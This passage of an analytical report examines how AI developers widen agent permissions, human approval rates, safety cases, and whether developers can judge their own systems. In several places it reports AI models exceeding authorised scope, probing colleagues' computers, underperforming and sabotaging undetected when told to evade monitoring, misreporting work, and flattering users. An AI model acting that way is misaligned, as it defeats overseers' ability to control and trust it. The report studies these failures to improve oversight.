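| Unattended work | Five minutes | All night |
| Number of copies | One per customer | Ten, comparing fares at once |
| Human approval | Before every submission | Only before payments above $200 |

The permissions interact. An agent that has a passport number but can reach only one airline's website has few ways to leak it, and an agent that can reach any website but has no private data has little to leak. An agent with both permissions can send the number anywhere. Similarly, a limit of $500 per copy allows $50,000 of mistakes if a hundred copies share a fault. Seven permissions with only two settings each have 128 combinations, too many to test thoroughly. The company should therefore widen one permission at a time, so that it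 knows which change to reverse if errors increase.

It should also enforce the limits outside the model. OpenAI's long-running model found ways around restrictions during its internal trial, and an instruction not to overspend is easier to get around than a $500 card limit enforced by the bank.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scales based on how the agent performs its tasks, on the agent's role and on the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, chose the user's role:

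| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves obstacles and signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the logs and can only switch the agent off |

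Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a simple one that runs calculations in the background all day has a lot. A developer can therefore improve its model without giving it more freedom.

They suggest finding an agent's level by first running it on a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person starts approving or rejecting its actions, then gives advice, and gets more involved each round until the agent reaches that rate. The agent's level is set by the least help it needed to get there. This measures competence, and a company shouldn't treat it as a safety test, because an agent that completes 95% of its tasks alone may do serious damage in the other 5%.

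Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates". A third party, such as a government institute or METR, would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. If the developer changed any of these, it would have to renew the certificate. This would give our company the outside reviewer it lacks, at least on how much autonomy to allow, but only if an organization offered the service and had the power to refuse certification.

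### An email agent that earns the right to send

Suppose our company also makes an email agent for small businesses. Email suits staged permissions because drafting is harmless and sending is final. Anthropic estimated in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, and its example was emailing a customer. The company might set these rules, with numbers chosen for illustration:

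| Stage | Test for promotion | Trigger for demotion |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | In 500 drafts, customers correct a fact or a recipient no more than 10 times | The agent opens a folder the customer has closed to it: the company cuts off its access to the inbox |
| Sends after the customer approves each email | 1,000 emails without a serious error, checked by company staff; customers also reject at least 18 of 20 planted bad drafts | One email leaves without approval, or customers miss more than 5 of the next 20 planted drafts |
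| Sends freely to known contacts and asks about anyone else | 3,000 emails without a serious error, and no success for hired attackers | One email gives confidential information to the wrong person |
| Sends freely to anyone, up to 50 emails a day | None: this is the last stage | One serious error, a new model or a new tool |

A serious error is one that a short apology can't fix, such as sending a client's prices to a competitor. If 3,000 emails contain no serious errors, the true rate could still be about 0.1%, by the 3/*n* rule. A business that sends 20 emails a day would need five months to send that many, so the company would have to combine the records of many customers. It could then offer the next stage to everyone and let cautious customers stay at the current one.

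Known contacts come before strangers because the customer has already chosen to deal with them, but they still carry some risk. A supplier's account may have been hijacked, and a colleague may be the wrong person to receive a note about her own salary.

In Feng and colleagues' terms, the customer is an operator for the first two stages, an approver at the known-contacts stage and close to an observer at the end. The agent skips the collaborator and consultant levels because the customer doesn't need to plan an ordinary email with it. A developer can use the five levels to describe a stage, but must work out the order of the stages from the task.

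OpenAI already sells agents that are close to the last stage. In September 2026 it launched "dots", which are based on GPT-6 Astra, run continuously, and handle email, text messages and recurring work. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI sent them 50,000 simulated emails, including 16,600 attacks meant to make them reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments, and none of the attacks succeeded. Human testers found weaknesses, mostly when the agent had very permissive instructions, and OpenAI changed the rules on when a dot must ask for confirmation.

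### Approving without reading

Having the customer approve each email protects people only if the customer reads it first, though this stage seems the safest way to let an agent act. The best data on approving without reading come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Anthropic's February study found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The default at the time was to ask before each action, so users were widening the agent's permissions themselves, without a test it had to pass first. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted work stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady, with no jump when a new model appeared, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Users' growing trust may have been another.

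Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction, so the interruptions don't show that they would notice a dangerous action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Careful users with a good agent and careless users could both produce that figure, so Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment. The vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and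 about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a separate program checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Adding the human check to the program would have cut the share of missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the program missed. At their overall rate they would have caught about 16, so the commands the program missed seem to have been harder for the testers to catch too.

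These testers were working on someone else's project and had little to lose, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its customers could do without approvals. However, its data from real use are consistent with the test results. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

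Careless approval also makes the evidence for promotion less reliable. Suppose customers reject 5 of our email agent's 1,000 drafts as wrong, but catch only a quarter of the errors that the company has planted. If real errors are about as easy to spot as planted ones, the agent made about 20, and 15 of them were sent. The company would see 995 approved emails and might conclude that the agent was ready for the next stage. This is why the rules for the email agent include planted drafts and a check by staff.

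One argument for asking users for approval is that they do read requests that are worth their time. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some may have preferred a different plan, but the gap suggests that developers should ask users to approve fewer, larger decisions. For example, an email agent could show the user a list of recipients, ask once whether to send them all reminders about unpaid invoices, and leave routine checks to a program.

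A trial in people's own work would settle most of this. The developer would randomly vary how often the agent asks for approval and whether it asks about plans or single actions. It would also plant errors, which software stops before they do damage, and count how many of them users catch. If users caught most errors when asked five times a day, approval would be a safeguard at that frequency, but if they still caught only one in seven, developers should stop treating it as one.

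### GPT-6 Astra's restricted functions

A developer can also give different users different functions of the same model. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after concluding that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security work, got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to follow within days. The public version could help with defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* notes that OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits.

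Only a small group of "alpha testers" received the full hacking functions. According to Fortune (2026), they included the American government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It planned to admit more users once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". This is too vague as a test for widening access, since outsiders couldn't tell whether Astra had met it.

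The company also prepared to narrow what the model may do. Accounts that OpenAI rates as higher-risk get a version that refuses a wider range of requests. A monitoring system similar to the one OpenAI uses internally can pause a task, or stop it if the model is running inside another company's software. Inside OpenAI, Astra had to pass alignment tests and then a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. This requirement partly addresses the complaint that companies watch their internal models less closely than their products.

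The steps can differ greatly in size. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of access. Blue removes the filters that block some ordinary defensive work, while Red offers models trained for advanced security research. In OpenAI's test of advanced hacking requests, the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, the same model under Blue 2.0%, and the special model under Red 95.0%. A user's clean record on Blue is therefore weak evidence of how they would use Red. OpenAI relies instead on identity checks, legal declarations, monitoring and, for individuals, hardware security keys. These are sensible defences against criminals, but they don't stop a model from going beyond what an honest user asked for, as Astra did in AISI's simulated test.

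OpenAI seems to have recognised this second problem. On 5 November it introduced a security model based on Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* stresses training to stay within the scope that researchers set. Training a model against the known fault before widening its use is better than waiting for a month without incidents and then removing the block.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would take such decisions away from developers. They propose three tiers: learning, with open access; exploration, with more identity checks as capability rises; and frontier, for vetted organisations only. A regulator or independent body would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field (*D*), and its use and safety record (*S*). The highest rating decides the tier:

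*T* = max(*T*_C, *T*_A, *T*_D, *T*_S)

Using the maximum score prevents a low score for capability from hiding a high one for autonomy, as an average could, but it can also be very strict. Toh and Jain put any system sold for autonomous operation in the frontier tier, so our email agent could be released to the public while it drafts emails, but only to vetted organisations once it sends them freely. That would be excessive for an agent that sends a florist's order confirmations. The model is a proposal that nobody has tried. Toh and Jain acknowledge that it depends on institutions to run it and on new evaluation methods, and that restricting frontier systems concentrates power in fewer hands.

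### Whether a record carries over to the next stage

Critics of staged permissions doubt that good behaviour at one stage predicts good behaviour at the next. Five hundred good drafts show that an agent writes well, but not whether it knows when to stay silent or what it would do if a stranger replied with a clever lie, because an agent that only drafts never faces these situations.

OpenAI's tests of dots show how behaviour can change when only the amount of work grows. Each test was a chain of tasks in which the agent's authority often changed without notice, so it had to infer the new limits from records and context. OpenAI flagged moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into another, in 8.6% of chains with seven tasks and 19.7% of chains with twelve. If every task had carried the same independent risk, the rate for the longer chains would have been about 14%. Much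 of the increase could therefore come from the extra work alone, though the agent may also get worse at keeping its limits apart. OpenAI saw no severe violations, and dots obeyed in all 17 tests in which their permissions explicitly changed. An email agent would probably follow a clear rule about known contacts better than an unwritten one about tact.

Companies are also tempted to use one product's record to justify wider permissions in another. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps, but the supporting data it published came only from coding. A program that recognises dangerous commands may be worse at recognising indiscreet emails.

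A model might also behave well because it has little authority or expects to be watched. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when testers told it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Astra did this on instruction, so the result doesn't show that it would do so on its own. But a clean log is weaker evidence of good behavior for such a model than for an older one that was worse at evading monitoring.

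Supporters can reply that a company can test much of the next stage before allowing it. While customers still approve every email, the agent can record which ones it would have sent without asking, and staff can check those for mistakes. This shadow run tests only the decision to send, so the company still has to learn how recipients react. It can do that by running the first days of each stage as a small pilot.

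The objection would be much weaker if developers published error rates from just before and just after each promotion, with the model unchanged. If agents that made fewer errors while drafting also made fewer serious errors when sending, a company could use the drafting record to decide which ones to promote. If the two rates were unrelated, the company would have to start each stage as cautiously as a new release.

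### Driverless cars and the pressure against demotion

Taking a permission back costs money and annoys customers, so critics expect companies to do it rarely. The launch of OpenAI's Astra model gives this view some support. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered release frustrated users and that Altman apologised and promised broader access soon. Fortune adds that OpenAI sees sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. Customers and investors rarely put similar pressure on a company to slow down.

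California leaves the decision about driverless cars to a regulator. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to carry paying passengers or freight. According to Automotive Fleet, the rules require at least 50,000 miles in each test phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, plus a structured safety case. The law firm Covington (2026) lists another requirement that AI developers could copy. A manufacturer needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, and must then meet further mileage and safety case requirements, so its old record doesn't automatically cover the new conditions.

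By the 3/*n* rule, 100,000 miles without a fatal crash would still be consistent with a fatal crash rate over 2,000 times the American average. The safety case therefore has to show that deaths will be rare, and the DMV has to judge whether it does.

The department has also sent a company back to the first stage. In October 2023, after one of Cruise's driverless cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, the department suspended the company's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. It declared the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business just over a year later. Few managers would risk that outcome for their own product, which is a good reason to let an outsider decide.

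Our company has no such authority above it, but it can make demotion harder to avoid. Claude Code does this on a small scale. If the checking program blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to ask for manual approval again, and no manager has to agree to the change. However, this hands control to users, who caught far fewer dangerous commands than the program did in Anthropic's own experiment. Users who know that something has just gone wrong may look harder. Demotion should reduce what the system may do, for example to drafting only, rather than just change who supervises it. Some permissions can be withheld at every stage. In auto mode, Anthropic intends its checking program never to approve sending secrets or private code outside, however good the agent's record.

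Permissions could also expire. If the right to send freely lapsed every three months unless the company renewed it with new evidence, managers would have to argue for keeping it instead of for removing it.

Developers do sometimes withdraw a product despite commercial pressure, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o. To show how often that pressure stops them, they would have to publish every occasion on which a system met a trigger for demotion, what they did about it and how many days it took. A count of demotions alone wouldn't be enough, because it could be low either because the system is safe or because the company is reluctant to demote it.

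## Whether a developer can judge its own system

Whichever option our company chooses, its own staff will decide what the evidence means. OpenAI had to do this before it restored access to its long-running model, and it judged everything the new safeguards had missed to be of low severity. In one case, the model ran a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to stop if the command hadn't timed out. In another, it tried to enter other employees' computers for no good reason. An outsider might have graded these cases the same way, but OpenAI had an interest in the result because it wanted its staff to have the model back.

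### What an outside reviewer adds

An outside reviewer has different blind spots from the developer and no stake in the launch. The reviewer can also block it if a law or contract provides for that.

A company can get some variety in its reviewers' blind spots by asking other departments to examine the system or by hiring people to attack it. How much this helps depends on how differently the reviewers think. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of missing a flaw. All three will miss it 6.4% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 40% of the time if they share the same blind spot. Colleagues who use the same tools and have read the same design documents are probably closer to sharing blind spots than to being independent.

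An outside reviewer's lack of a stake in the launch is harder to imitate. Suppose a launch is worth $10 million to the company and a serious failure would do $1 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $100 million. Leaving aside the benefit to customers, the launch is worthwhile overall only if the chance of failure is below 1%, but the company expects to profit if it is below 10%. It could honestly estimate the chance at 5% and still launch. Wishful thinking may also lower the estimate. In a start-up where everyone owns shares, even the safety staff have a stake, though the company can pay them in cash and keep their bonuses independent of the launch date.

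Outside reviewers have biases too. An independent reviewer may be too cautious, because reviewers get blamed for clearing a dangerous system but rarely for delaying a good one. A reviewer who hopes to be hired again may be too lenient.

A veto is the easiest of these to put in writing, but the company that grants it can also revoke it.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

The simplest substitute for outside review is a rule written before anyone has seen the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ranks dangerous capabilities and commits the company not to deploy a model rated "High" until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. For a "Critical" model, it also requires safeguards during development. But someone at OpenAI still decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

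The developer can also change the rule it judges its system by. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which were missing from the final version published in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. Outsiders know about the change only because xAI had published the draft. Our company could send its thresholds to a lawyer or a customer before testing begins, so that it could not change them unnoticed.

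### The structure of a safety case

A safety case has to connect all the evidence to the decision, whereas a threshold covers only one measurement. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases, while the debate about using them for frontier AI is only beginning. Anthropic published some sketches of safety cases in 2024 and warned that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages.

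Suppose our company wants to switch on payment for its fifty pilot customers. It claims that the agent will not cost anyone more than $500 or send a passport number to anyone but the airline, and that staff will notice a bad booking within a day. A very short case, with invented results, might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't spend more than $500 | The bank enforces the limit, whatever the agent tries | 200 attempted overpayments, all declined | The customer has a second saved card with no limit |
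| Passport numbers reach only the airline | The network blocks every other site | Logs of 2,000 replayed bookings | The airline's page passes on what travellers type to an advertising firm |
| Staff notice a bad booking within a day | Two employees read every booking | They found 19 of 20 planted errors | Nobody reads bookings at weekends |

The last column is the most useful. The bank declined all 200 overpayments, but another 2,000 attempts with the same card would not show what happens with a second card, which somebody has to think of trying.

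The claims about money and passports rest on control arguments, in which a developer argues that safeguards will prevent harm even if the system misbehaves. Stelling and colleagues distinguish these from inability arguments (that the system lacks the dangerous ability) and alignment arguments (that it is unlikely to attempt harm). Alignment arguments are the hardest for a developer to support with tests, because a model may recognise a test and behave better.

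A case that depends on many claims can also look stronger than it is. If our company is 95% confident in each of the three claims and its doubts are independent, it can be only 86% confident in all of them. With twenty such claims, the figure falls to 36%. A reviewer should therefore ask how many claims must be true for the case to hold, and look for safeguards that would still work if another failed.

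### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The same day, it proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

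The proposal puts someone in charge of attacking the argument. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the process would work like this:

1. The training team writes the case, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. A colleague writes a dissent that looks for holes in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk.
3. The training team answers the dissent.
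4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
5. If staff leave a high-priority alert unanswered for too long during training, the run pauses automatically.

Auditors would get enough access to check the case, and OpenAI would hold the leader in charge of the run responsible for it in performance reviews.

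The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that these guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release.

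In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomed the September list but doubted that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted OpenAI to count a misaligned attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right. If the agent tries to send a passport number to a stranger and the network blocks it, the company can still argue that its controls work, but it can no longer argue that the agent wouldn't try.

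### Who can block a launch

Internal reviewers can often only advise. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Giving each senior reviewer a veto is an improvement, because any one of them can then stop a run. But the reviewers are still executives of the company that wants the model. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and ordinary technical staff.

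A team that can block a launch also needs the means to investigate the system. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its available computing power to Superalignment, a team working on the control of future systems. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the team never received it and that leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. A formal veto may offer little protection if safety staff have to ask the launch's supporters for equipment.

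Even the American government's advice leaves the decision to the company. In October 2026, CAISSI and two security agencies published voluntary practices for training and testing advanced agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should have independent outsiders assess their controls, but start or resume work when their own senior leadership is satisfied with the risk.

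A board committee is less involved in the launch and can put pressure on executives whom no employee could overrule, but it mostly learns what managers tell it. In its November account, OpenAI states only that decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. A stricter rule would require the company to send every dissent to the committee unedited and to publish its reasons for overriding any of them. Our company's board might consist of two founders and an investor, all of whom want the launch, so it would need at least one member who owns no shares.

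### Staff who know something is wrong

Employees sometimes see a problem before any reviewer does. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring new models during testing. A longer version of their New York Times report, DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, adds that the executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible to meet the release date. The two employees said no further security measures followed. OpenAI responded that it has internal channels for safety concerns and takes all reports seriously.

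This is the most direct evidence that commercial pressure distorted a judgement about testing, though it comes from unnamed employees and messages they showed reporters. It also shows that a reporting channel isn't enough if it leads back to the people responsible for the deadline. Reports should go to someone who can stop the work and is required to answer in writing.

Staff may also need to consult outsiders, which can get them fired. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni said in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they had acted within the working norms of the time and that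 their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI denied that it had fired them for raising concerns. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, cited clear violations of its information policy and a further breach that the letter didn't mention.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. But even if the company is right, other employees may now hesitate to call an expert. A company can reduce that hesitation by specifying in advance which outside body staff may contact and what material they may share with it.

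### Publishing the evidence

Publishing results exposes them to people with different blind spots and no stake in the system, but usually after the deployment decision. Its value also depends on whether those people can check the results. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders for shared capability thresholds. Before a model crossed each threshold, its developer would have to show that adequate safeguards were in place. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It has published its own models' results, but third parties can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories.

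Large developers can also face fines of up to $1 million in California for violating their own published frameworks, according to Stelling and colleagues, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

### Grades for twelve safety frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, graded the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (fulfilled to the highest standard), and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". They weighted four areas of risk management equally.

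Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion:

| Area | Median | Best answers combined | A common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | No process for finding new kinds of risk; nobody scored above 10% |
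| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% | No clear statement of how much risk is acceptable; all below 25% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% | Research plans in place of safeguards against loss of control |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | No executive risk officer (median 0%); no role for internal audit at seven companies |

The gap between typical and best practice is largest in governance, so internal checks on decisions are where companies could improve most by copying one another. Appointing a risk officer, for example, requires no scientific breakthrough. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, while most companies described no such position.

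The grades apply to documents, and a company may do better or worse than it promises. xAI released Grok 4 without the published evaluation results its framework had committed it to. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch anything. Graders can disagree widely. SaferAI gave Meta 21%, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave it 5%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third, so the outside judges had their own conflict of interest, which they disclosed. They graded an Anthropic policy that the company replaced in February 2026, so the ranking may no longer hold.

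Low scores do not all have the same cause. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) classify problems by whether scientists disagree about the answer, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies fail to do what everyone agrees on. They find open problems at every stage from planning to mitigation, including the decision to deploy. One arises at the start, when a developer defines what its system is for. Methods for anticipating the misuse of a general-purpose system are immature, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse theirs. An outside reviewer could insist on a list, but where scientists disagree about how to measure a danger, the reviewer would have no reliable way to measure it either.

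### Knowledge against interest

The argument for self-assessment is that a developer knows more about its system than outsiders do. Its staff have the training data, the logs and months of experience with the system, while the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. OpenAI's own monitoring found the failures of its long-running model, and its own tests led it to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

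Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks companies should publish rough commitments, try them out and keep revising them, as they do with their products. His reasons are that nobody can study the accidents of systems that don't exist yet, and that mature risk management could take decades. Governments find this approach harder because each change to a law can start a new political fight. He also suggests that laws could require third-party audits while leaving the details to companies. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

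He also proposes that critics look at how often companies revise their rules and whether they resolve the questions they had left open. This is a fair test, and the record on it is mixed. Karnofsky himself found few public revisions by the end of 2024. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated back to 2023. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company moved much faster. It had guidelines for safety cases within eleven weeks and was using safety cases by November. Companies can evidently improve their own rules quickly, but in this case it took an attack on another company. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without clear justification.

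David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned and wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", according to *‘Time for trial and error is over’* in The Business Times. He wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra supports OpenAI's reply, but it was a fairly easy one. According to Mowshowitz, Altman treated it as ordinary business, because the model would not have been good for users. Customers dislike an agent that misreports its work, so the company's interest matched the public's. A harder case would be a booking agent that found cheap fares by breaking into an airline's computers. Customers might love it, and the developer would have to give up sales to hold it back.

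Developers can know a system well and still miss faults that outsiders find. The best example involving a model's behaviour is AISI's simulation, which cast doubt on OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra kept to its authorised scope better than an older model. Since the tasks differed from OpenAI's, the result shows a gap in the company's tests but doesn't show that it misread its own results. Outside testers also noticed that the updated GPT-4o flattered users excessively, though only after its release. Independent security researchers told The New York Times that they had found bugs in OpenAI's own systems, rather than its models, that exposed employees' internal communications, and that the company initially disregarded them. OpenAI maintains that it acted immediately on such reports.

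None of this shows how often outside reviewers do better than the developer, because reviews that find only what the developer already knew rarely make the news.

### Two verdicts on the same system

Directly comparing developers' judgments of their own systems with outsiders' judgments would settle much of the dispute. For each system due for release, the developer's launch team and an outside team would get the same evidence and access. Before seeing the other's answer, each team would record whether it would release the system and how likely it thought a serious incident would be within six months.

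If developers don't lean towards release, they should be the more lenient side in about half of their disagreements with outsiders. With 20 disagreements, chance alone would make them the more lenient side in 15 or more only about 2% of the time. A count that high would reveal a difference between the two sides, but not which was right, since the outsiders might be too cautious.

Researchers could test this by comparing the forecasts with what happened. One common measure is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if there was an incident and 0 if there wasn't. Lower scores are better. If an incident occurred, a forecast of 2% would score 0.96 and a forecast of 30% would score 0.49. Systems that weren't released would have no outcome to compare, so both teams should also judge test systems in which a separate group has hidden known faults.

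If the launch team and outsiders judged the system differently, a team of employees whose pay did not depend on the launch would help to explain why. If these employees agreed with the outsiders, the likely cause would be the launch team's stake, and the company could remove much of the bias by changing who judges the system and how it pays them. If they made the same mistakes as the launch team, the cause would more likely be a shared blind spot, and the company would need people from elsewhere.

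Transluce's study of OpenAI's tests could provide a first pair of verdicts to compare, one from the developer and one from an outsider, if OpenAI recorded its own assessment before it saw the findings. Our company could do the same on a small scale by writing down its verdict on the booking agent, then paying an outsider a fixed fee to judge the same evidence without seeing the company's verdict.

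## When waiting is worth its cost for a single developer

After judging its own work as honestly as it can, our company may conclude that its booking agent has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Releasing it immediately might be justified if a failure would cost little, but not if a failure could ruin the company. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) derives a rule for this choice. Most of the paper concerns two rival firms, but it starts with a developer that has the market to itself.

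### The rule

The model has two periods. The system is either safe or unsafe, and the developer believes it is unsafe with probability λ. A safe system earns a profit of 1 in each period it is on sale. If the developer releases an unsafe system, it causes a catastrophe in that same period and the developer loses *L*. Profits and losses in the second period count δ times as much as those in the first.

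A developer that releases at once learns by the end of the first period whether the system is safe, and can withdraw an unsafe one before it does further harm. A developer that waits can use the first period for testing. The test detects an unsafe system with probability β and never raises a false alarm about a safe one. The expected payoffs are:

- Release now: (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λ*L*
- Test first, and release if the test finds nothing: δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)*L*]
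- Withhold: 0

Under immediate release, a safe system earns a profit in both periods, and an unsafe one costs *L* once. Under testing, a safe system earns only in the second period, but an unsafe one does damage only if the test misses it. Subtracting the second payoff from the first shows that the developer should prefer immediate release to testing when

λ < 1 / (1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]*L*)

Testing is better than withholding when

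λ < 1 / (1 + (1 − β)*L*)

Suppose a failure would cost our company nine times what a safe agent earns in a period, both periods count equally, and the test catches 80% of unsafe systems (*L* = 9, δ = 1, β = 0.8). The company should then release the agent now if the risk is below 12%, test first if it is between 12% and 36%, and withhold the agent if it is above 36%.

| Risk that the agent is unsafe | Release now | Test first | Withhold |
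|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **1.45** | 0.86 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.20 | **0.44** | 0 |
| 40% | −2.40 | −0.12 | **0** |

Of 100 agents that each carry a 20% risk, 20 would be unsafe, and the test would catch 16 of them. Of the 84 that pass, 4 would be unsafe, so a clean test lowers the risk from 20% to about 5%. For an agent that starts at 36%, a clean test lowers the risk only to 10%. At 10%, the expected profit from one period on sale (0.9) equals the expected loss (0.1 × 9), so a clean test would not justify releasing an agent that starts above 36%.

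When both periods count equally, the lower threshold means that the company should wait if the loss it expects the test to prevent, λβ*L*, is greater than the profit it expects to give up while the test runs, 1 − λ. At a 20% risk, the test prevents an expected loss of 1.44, and the company expects to give up 0.8 in profit.

### When the test is too weak to matter

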